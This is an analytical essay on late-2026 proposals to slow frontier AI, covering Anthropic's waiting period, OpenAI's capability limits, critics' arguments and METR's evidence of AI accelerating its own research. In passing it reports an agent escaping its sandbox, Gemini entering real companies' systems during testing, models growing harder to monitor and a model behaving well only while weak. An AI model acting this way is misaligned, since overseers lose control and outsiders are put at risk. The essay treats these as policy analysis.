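Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Over six generations, the 14-day wait would add less than three months. The legal wait would add a year or a year and a half.

Even these figures are upper bounds, because the company's engineers and older models would keep working during each wait. If research with the older models goes 80 percent as fast as it would with the new one, each day of waiting delays progress by only a fifth of a day, and six waits of 90 days delay the sixth generation by 108 days. The 80 percent is invented, but the waiting period could come close to adding a year only if the older models contributed very little.

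METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. A wait that doubled the length of the cycle would roughly cancel that gain, so even the strictest version of the opening proposal would at best return Anthropic to about its pace before AI began to help so much. A 14-day wait would leave most of the gain in place.

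The statistician Olle Häggström reached the figure of 84 days himself and found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumes that people lose control after six more generations of AI, which he says may be far too many.

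His total leaves out Anthropic's other measures. Adding the six weeks by which the company has postponed its next training run brings the total to 126 days, or about four months, which is still much less than a year.

Amodei's better reply is that the waiting period is meant for a time when AI development is faster. If AI cut the development cycle from 90 days to 10, a 14-day wait would more than double it, and a 60-day wait would make it seven times as long. However fast development became, a company that waited 60 days after each model could produce only about six generations a year. He calls the wait a speed limit because it would do little at today's pace but matter a great deal if development sped up.

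A speed limit of this kind has two weaknesses. It restricts the number of steps in a year but not their size, so a company could try to make each generation a bigger leap. And the legal wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so a company might divide one large improvement into several small ones, each below that threshold. An agency could counter both tactics if it measured capability well and used its power to extend the wait.

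Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever anyone else does. Amodei's position rests on how close the competition is. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a four-month lead could lose all of it by waiting 60 days twice. The frontier would then move at its rivals' pace. That limits what one company can achieve by waiting, though one fewer company would be pushing the frontier forward.

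### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. In the company's statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also propose limiting the level of capability, by restricting how far superintelligence may exceed people. They would raise the limit as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, a proposal much like Amodei's fifth principle.

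The case for limiting AI's level of capability does not depend on speed. If a system far beyond human understanding would be uncontrollable, it would be uncontrollable whether people took two years to build it or twenty. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to get better at understanding such systems. On limiting capability, OpenAI goes further than Amodei's waiting period, which would allow any level of capability as long as it was reached slowly.

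Enforcing a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it predicts fragments of words.) If it gives the word that actually follows a probability of 1 in 20 each time, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 equally likely words. A better model might give the right words a probability of 1 in 10, for a perplexity of 10. When the probabilities vary, the formula takes their geometric mean:

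perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word of the text, and n is the number of words. A lower score is better. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it with little compute while still training a model, before the model can act on anything. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Pachocki called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He concedes two problems with perplexity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because each laboratory divides text into fragments differently. Perplexity also fails to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step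 reasoning. A model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems while its perplexity stays the same, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system.

Perplexity also does not measure what OpenAI wants to limit. A model that learns more football results will predict the sports pages better without becoming harder to control. People's skill at guessing the next word is a poor guide to how well they can run a laboratory or outwit an opponent, so a perplexity score cannot show how far a model exceeds them.

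OpenAI's choice for the first threshold is better. To pass it, a developer would have to satisfy criteria focused on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Monitorability is directly relevant to control, and OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it or what would happen to one that did not. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the proposal would have stopped any model that OpenAI has built so far.

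OpenAI also does not specify what role governments should play. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but gives no procedure for making that decision. Three years earlier, it admitted that it did not know how to design one. Altman has called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is best read as a statement of what a future standard should cover.

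### The delays so far

Both companies have already slowed some of their work. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

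Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that he will extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety in January. In recent months the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. It also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

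Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the CEO calls a six-week delay "very substantial" for a race this close. But smaller research projects continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News. Some of them may improve the training run when it starts, which would let the company recover part of the lost time.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from the next model, but Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

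Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who uses Anthropic's models, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The one piece of supporting evidence is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where it told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company postponed something.

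The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic exempts safety and security research, and it decides for itself what qualifies. The boundary is unclear because teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better research assistant. An embedded evaluator could check the company's computing records against its promise, but Tech Trenches found no mention in Amodei's essay of anyone doing so.

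Evaluators have at least gained some access to AI companies. METR worked at Anthropic from August to late October and published its findings on 5 November, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz thinks that laboratories have fallen short of giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, and a bank could give it too, but bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas an AI company can still decide how much evaluators see.

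Outsiders also cannot reproduce OpenAI's perplexity scores, which the company published at some competitive risk but calculated with internal code. For now, companies themselves supply most of the evidence that they have slowed down.

### Motives, and rules that suit the incumbents

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that the timing fits a pattern, since each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or financing event. The author admits he cannot prove that anyone planned it.

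The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many such events. Between the two essays, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day in that period was within 17 days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would also have looked suspicious. The share price is also weak evidence. It rose about 7 percent on the morning of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

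Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June, though outsiders cannot tell how large its lead was or how much of it the company gave up. Amodei also argues that a careful company can improve its rivals, because its safety practices attract skilled recruits and rivals then copy those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

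David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued more bluntly that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he really believes that frontier AI could end humanity. The source for this is Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost. Amodei would answer that other companies would build the technology anyway, and that he can make it safer by taking part. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. The promise would be worth much more with a test that the company could fail, and Amodei has not published one.

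Other critics say that the rules themselves would protect established companies. After its share sale, Anthropic can easily afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a three-month wait, but a new laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulator honest, although its officials could shut down whole businesses.

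The rules would spare most small companies, because they apply only at or near the frontier, where training a model is already extremely expensive. The waiting period could even hurt the market leader, because a company three months ahead would lose much of its lead if it had to wait 60 to 90 days while others caught up. Another critic used this point to accuse Anthropic of wanting the government to hold its competitors back because it had fallen behind. The two objections conflict, since the wait cannot mainly protect the leader and also mainly help the companies behind it. The worry about costs is more convincing when applied to testing and evaluators, but Congress could reduce the burden by paying for both out of a levy that rises with a company's spending on computing power.

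Amodei has not adequately answered Le Pogam's point about the regulator. An agency that can block any frontier model could favour a politically friendly company or punish a hostile one. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would help make those procedures a real safeguard.

A company's private requests to legislators are the best evidence of its motives. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37-page text became public three days later. Tech Trenches describes the bill as much weaker than Amodei's essay. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state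 rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Soon afterwards an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have given the public a stronger proposal than it gave Congress. Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period. Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*, 2026). If a bill with a 60-day wait reaches the new Congress, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to support it, oppose it or try to weaken it.

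## The case for keeping the present pace

Any federal law to slow AI down would have to get past President Trump, who opposes the idea. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, reporters asked him whether the industry needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, several investors and some advocates of freely available models also oppose a coordinated slowdown, for different reasons, some much better than others.

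### How large they think the risk is

Trump and Huang think the risk is very small. On 14 September Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* recounts. Later that week Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. (Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.)

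If the risk were zero, the case for speed would need little else, because any delay would postpone medical and economic benefits without making anyone safer. But zero is a very strong claim. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths, so the risk would have to be far smaller before anyone could ignore it. Huang's date also matters, since someone could agree with him about 2030 and still worry about 2035.

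Huang's evidence is that earlier alarms came to nothing. At the Los Angeles conference he mentioned predictions that AI would replace radiologists and would soon write 90 percent of software, according to *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, a Vietnamese report from Soha. The software example is weak. By June Amodei was reporting that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies, so that prediction looks premature rather than baseless. False alarms about jobs are also weak evidence that people can control a system more capable than themselves.

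Others accept that the danger may be serious but still oppose a coordinated slowdown. Goertzel grants the risks are real. Zuckerberg thinks a laboratory should slow down when safety requires it. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, wants independent evaluations. Besides citing the benefits of AI, people who hold this position have to show that a slowdown would fail or create dangers of its own.

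Critics of Amodei often point to his commercial motives, but they can be suspected of the same. Nvidia sells the chips used to train new models. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that several major AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent after Amodei's first essay, so investors who held them had a reason to want his advice ignored. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the appeals for restraint self-serving and suggested that talk of danger could be useful "hype & puffery" before a stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* Motives on both sides are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they do not show which side is right.

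### Leadership over China

The administration's main argument is that slowing down would let China overtake the United States and decide how the rest of the world uses AI. The strongest version of this argument concerns human rights as well as national power. A government that already censors its press and watches its citizens could do both far more thoroughly with a superintelligence, and sell the same tools to other governments. Amodei shares this fear of autocracies.

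The argument assumes that the United States would control the superintelligence it built. That is a fair assumption about a factory or a missile, but if the first superintelligence escaped its developers' control, it would matter little whether they were American or Chinese. The argument also assumes that a slowdown would end the American lead rather than shorten it, which depends on how long the lead is and how China would respond.

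An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post replies that the United States should seek a global agreement with China, but that even without one there is "no reason to charge ahead at full speed". It points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union caught up. This is a useful warning against assuming that the world is safest when one country is far ahead, but it is weaker evidence that a close race is safe. The two superpowers came close to nuclear war in 1962, when both had the bomb, and a bomb cannot escape its owner and act by itself, as a superintelligent AI might.

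Anyone who relies on Trump's argument should welcome a treaty that also slowed China, because the argument would then lose its main premise. Huang would not welcome one, because his case for speed does not depend on what China does. When CBS asked him how slowing down might affect America's position against China, he said that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. For now Beijing shows little enthusiasm for Amodei's version of restraint, and Goertzel notes that it denounced the September essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

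### The administration's policy

Trump's position is more complicated than his posts suggest. He has said the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, and he insists he is not playing down the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). But he wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). His officials had held back some frontier models earlier in the year.

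His policy since then has been to manage the risks without slowing development. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document that creates no enforceable federal requirements. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on any faults.

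In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead. The force has since met the AI companies. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from iDNES.cz, says the companies promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want the committee overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027.

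The accord could improve safety at the present pace if the auditors are good and the companies listen to them. It has no equivalent of Amodei's waiting period or capability threshold, so a company could receive a damning audit and train its next model anyway. IANS adds that the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. The administration will also face a more hostile Congress from January. Democrats argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

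### Letting each company set its own pace

In a reply to Amodei on 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, and could do so without waiting for others (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company whose product does harm faces "significant liability". He expects trust and alignment to become the most important capabilities that distinguish models, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. On this view, competition speeds up safety research because safety is one of the things laboratories compete on.

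Zuckerberg's example is Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months because of safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Huang similarly says that a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

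This works well for faults that customers notice and suffer from. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer complains or switches to a rival. But the victims of the Hugging Face attack had not chosen to use the agents that attacked them. Customers also cannot punish a fault they cannot see, as when a model behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. This gap grows with the size of the accident, so liability is weakest against the accidents that matter most for survival. With extinction the incentive fails completely, because nobody would be left to sue.

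Some people who doubt the pacing campaign, as Zuckerberg does, lack his confidence in the incentives. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" that might serve commercial ends, but he believes AI companies have little reason to slow down individually. The investor Gene Munster compared the proposed slowdown to going from 200 to 195 miles an hour and said there was "no way" the companies would measurably back off. If he is right, we should not expect them to move at whatever pace safety requires.

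Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were scary enough, they should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, adding that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. This is a fair challenge to any company that says it is frightened of its own work. But the companies may need permission for such an agreement, because competition law can forbid rivals to make one.

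Zuckerberg's position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest. He calls independent evaluators "industry best practice" and says Meta has committed a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement. That is a kind of slowdown, although a company with enormous data centres could keep this commitment and still use a great deal of computing power for self-improvement. In late September he again said companies could pause over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He and Amodei disagree mainly about what should happen when one company pauses and another doesn't.

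### Learning by building

Huang thinks that engineers will make AI safe by building and testing it, so a laboratory that stopped building would also stop finding faults. He separates real faults, which engineers can trace to a cause, repair and prevent, from predictions of doom, which he considers unscientific. He prefers remedies such as sandboxes and independent tests, much like financial audits. He also argues that faults are most likely to appear in the laboratories with the most computing power, and that these laboratories should respond by becoming proper engineering organisations with more monitoring.

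Amodei concedes much of this when he dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023. A supporter of the present pace can make the same argument against a pause today. The models of 2026 may be poor guides to those of 2029, so researchers who spend two years studying them may learn little that applies to later models.

This counts against a slowdown only if safety research is short of new models, and the evidence suggests that it is also short of time. Anthropic's security repairs and OpenAI's efforts to contain its agents did not have to wait for a stronger model. Existing models would also stay in use during a slowdown, so researchers could keep learning from their deployment. Amodei told a conference in September that even if progress froze, companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of what the technology could already offer.

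Learning from mistakes also requires that the mistakes stay small. Huang distinguishes between self-improvement inside a laboratory, which he calls a mixture of familiar techniques, and the release of products, where strict controls apply. But in recent accidents, models affected systems outside the laboratory before release. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, after it unexpectedly gained access to the internet. Google said that the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Huang could fairly call this a success for testing, because Google discovered the fault and nobody reported serious harm. But the test put outsiders at risk, and the outcome depended partly on the model stopping.

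The need to learn by building is a strong argument against a long halt to all frontier development, but a much weaker one against a schedule that allows several new generations of models a year, as Amodei's waiting period would.

### The danger of a sudden jump

A pause might also make the eventual danger worse. If companies stop training new models but keep buying chips, and researchers keep finding better methods, they build up unused capacity, which AI researchers call an overhang. When the pause ends, someone could use all of it at once and produce a model far more capable than any people have studied. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI preferred an early start and gradual progress, partly because there would be less of an overhang.

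The longer a pause lasts, the larger the overhang. If the stock of chips doubles each year and better methods triple what developers can get from each chip, effective computing power grows sixfold a year, or by a factor of 6ᵗ over a pause of *t* years.

| Length of the halt | Growth in effective computing power while it lasts |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 times |
| 60 days | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 1.6 times |
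| 1 year | 6 times |
| 2 years | 36 times |

These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that the argument has little force against the waits Amodei proposes and considerable force against a halt of several years. They also hold only if companies keep buying chips they could not use for training. That is plausible, because companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, said in September that the debate had not changed his long-term outlook "in the least", partly because demand was moving from training to everyday use.

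Even a large overhang cannot normally make a dangerous model arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. If development stopped for two years and then caught up overnight, AI would reach the same level of capability on the same day as it would have otherwise, and in practice somewhat later. But researchers would lose the chance to study the intermediate models that would have been built along the way. The overhang argument is therefore right only if researchers would learn more from two years with those models than from two years of uninterrupted work on safety.

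Governments could also end a halt in stages. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, for example, the new department could raise the computing threshold a little each year instead of removing it all at once. This would be difficult if companies had already bought the chips and were lobbying to use them, but the risk of a sudden jump comes from ending a pause badly, not from the pause itself.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

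Some people fear a government powerful enough to ban superintelligent AI more than they fear the technology. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a world government strong enough to enforce a global ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. A system for preventing superintelligence could threaten human rights in the same way superintelligence could, by giving a few officials control over everyone else.

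The surveillance needed to enforce a halt depends on how many chips a company would need to break it. The Sanders and Casar pause begins at 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 1,300 of the best chips of 2024 running nonstop for 90 days. In practice it would take more, because chips rarely run at full speed. Inspectors could look for that many chips in large data centres without inspecting private computers.

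The task becomes harder each year. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for an equally capable model to a third every year, the 1,300 chips would fall to about 16 after four years, few enough to fit in two servers. To stop such a model, a government would have to track small purchases, inspect ordinary offices and perhaps watch what researchers publish. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of about eight chips, which would require close to this level of monitoring from the start.

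Defenders of a ban can reply that a chip register need not record anyone's messages, just as an aircraft register doesn't record what passengers talk about. This is true of counting chips but less true of checking their use, because an inspector has to tell forbidden training from permitted use. Belrose's objection is therefore a serious one to a worldwide ban lasting decades, but a weak one to a waiting period for a few companies whose data centres everyone can already find.

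Continuing at the present pace does not keep power widely spread either. A company that built the first superintelligence could gain more control over other people's lives than any chip inspector would have. Even without a slowdown, the government is taking a closer interest in AI and has put the head of its intelligence services in charge.

### Open models as a check on monopoly

Dorsey would accept outside scrutiny of AI companies but not limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Supporters of open models share this worry. The developer of an open model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough chips can run or change it. If many people have such models, no company can cut them all off or dictate what their AI will say.

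Goertzel, who has long promoted decentralised AI, gives this a psychological basis. He thinks sincere worry about AI is mixed with self-interest and "a particular flavor of elitism". He sees little point in trying to get the technology into the right hands, because any person, company or nation can go bad under pressure. In his August essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made a similar but less philosophical case for spreading the power and benefits of advanced AI beyond a handful of companies, institutions or governments.

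Open models can check a monopoly only if they are nearly as good as the monopolist's, and at present they are not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, described a very large gap between open and closed models in mid-November, and noted that nobody had released an open model in the class of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The present pace has therefore not produced the balance that supporters of openness want. Slowing only the leading companies might do more to produce it, because open developers could catch up. Arora similarly warned that industry-wide coordination could give open-source AI an advantage. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports both "deliberate pacing" and broad access to open and closed models.

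Nobody can recall a published model, which makes human survival harder to protect. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can switch it off for every user, but copies of an open model remain on machines around the world, and users can remove the safeguards. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says that "the genie's out of the bottle", because some open models can already behave dangerously. He is right that a slowdown would not remove that danger, but it would give defenders more time before the next, stronger open model is released.

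Wide access to AI protects well against monopoly as long as the worst that one user can do is survivable. Once a single copy could cause a catastrophe, safety would depend on the least careful person who had one. Publishing a superintelligence also might not spread power very far, because most people do not own enough chips to run it.

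## How near superintelligence is and whether AI is speeding itself up

Every argument about pace depends partly on how near superintelligence is. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody knows what the last steps would be, but researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving and have begun to estimate how much of the improvement comes from AI itself.

### Why some people doubt that it is near

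In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly. But they argue that a method changes the world only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. They expect this to take decades. Electric motors spread slowly for this reason. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one big motor, and the large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

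Amodei's remark that companies use perhaps 5 or 10 percent of what AI already offers supports this view. Sales figures fit it less well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's had.

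The argument from slow adoption has a larger gap because it overlooks AI companies. Hospitals and law firms have to satisfy regulators and retrain staff, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. AI could therefore improve itself quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed, and self-improvement matters most for the survival test.

LeCun's doubts concern language models themselves. In 2023 he argued that if a model has a small chance p of making a mistake at each word, its chance of getting n words right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, that is about 61 percent for 50 words and less than 1 percent for 500. This assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but today's models can notice an error and go back. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic was reporting that Claude could work alone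 for more than 30 hours to build an office chat application. LeCun also argues that text teaches a model too little about the physical world. That doubt has held up better, because nearly all the measurements of progress come from work done on a computer.

Deep learning, the technique behind these models, seems to have kept advancing since the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that it was hitting a wall. GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has continued since. His more lasting complaint is that the models are unreliable, which measurements partly support.

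### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original tasks ranged from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model can do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

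The newsletter argued in May 2025 that METR's results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, METR thought horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Metavert's later *METR Benchmarking* gives a shorter doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158, and a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, so a 12-hour horizon would reach about two working weeks after one more year.

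Succeeding half the time is a low standard, though. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The gap suggests, much as Marcus would expect, that length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI, and that the model fails at some quick jobs while managing some long ones.

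Unreliability matters less in an AI laboratory than in a hospital. Four independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, give a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but this helps only if somebody can tell which one did. A researcher trying to make code faster can test each attempt, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment usually has only one. Marcus could therefore be right about much of the economy but wrong about AI research.

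Time horizons can no longer settle whether AI progress is accelerating this year, because the measurement is failing. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. As of October 2026, METR had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### When the loop runs away

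Recursive self-improvement can speed up without limit, or it can level off because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas and wait for scarce chips.

Suppose a new model makes a laboratory's research 10 percent faster. The extra speed makes the next model better than it would have been, which adds a further boost, and so on. Let r be the ratio of each boost to the one before. This ratio is higher when better AI is very useful for research, and lower when the next improvement is much harder to find.

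| Round | Research speed if r = 0.5 | Research speed if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 125 |
| 3 | 118 | 148 |
| 4 | 119 | 181 |
| 5 | 119 | 232 |
| 6 | 120 | 308 |

When r is below 1, the boosts add up to 10 ÷ (1 − r) percent, which is 20 percent if r is 0.5. Research remains faster than before but stops accelerating. When r is above 1, each boost is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit until something lowers r. A shortage of chips could lower r, as could problems that only slow experiments can solve.

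The two columns are identical after the first round, so a single measurement of speed, however high, cannot show whether the loop will run away. A large one-time boost with a low r can double the pace of research without raising it further.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

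Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which puts many different tests on one scale. The method resembles the statistics behind some school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that they best fit this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

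Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changes its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Scores that rise twice as fast show that AI is improving twice as fast only if the later points were as hard to earn as the earlier ones, and nobody knows whether they were.

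The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason, which METR suggests, is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025. That would make its recent pace look more dramatic than the whole field's.

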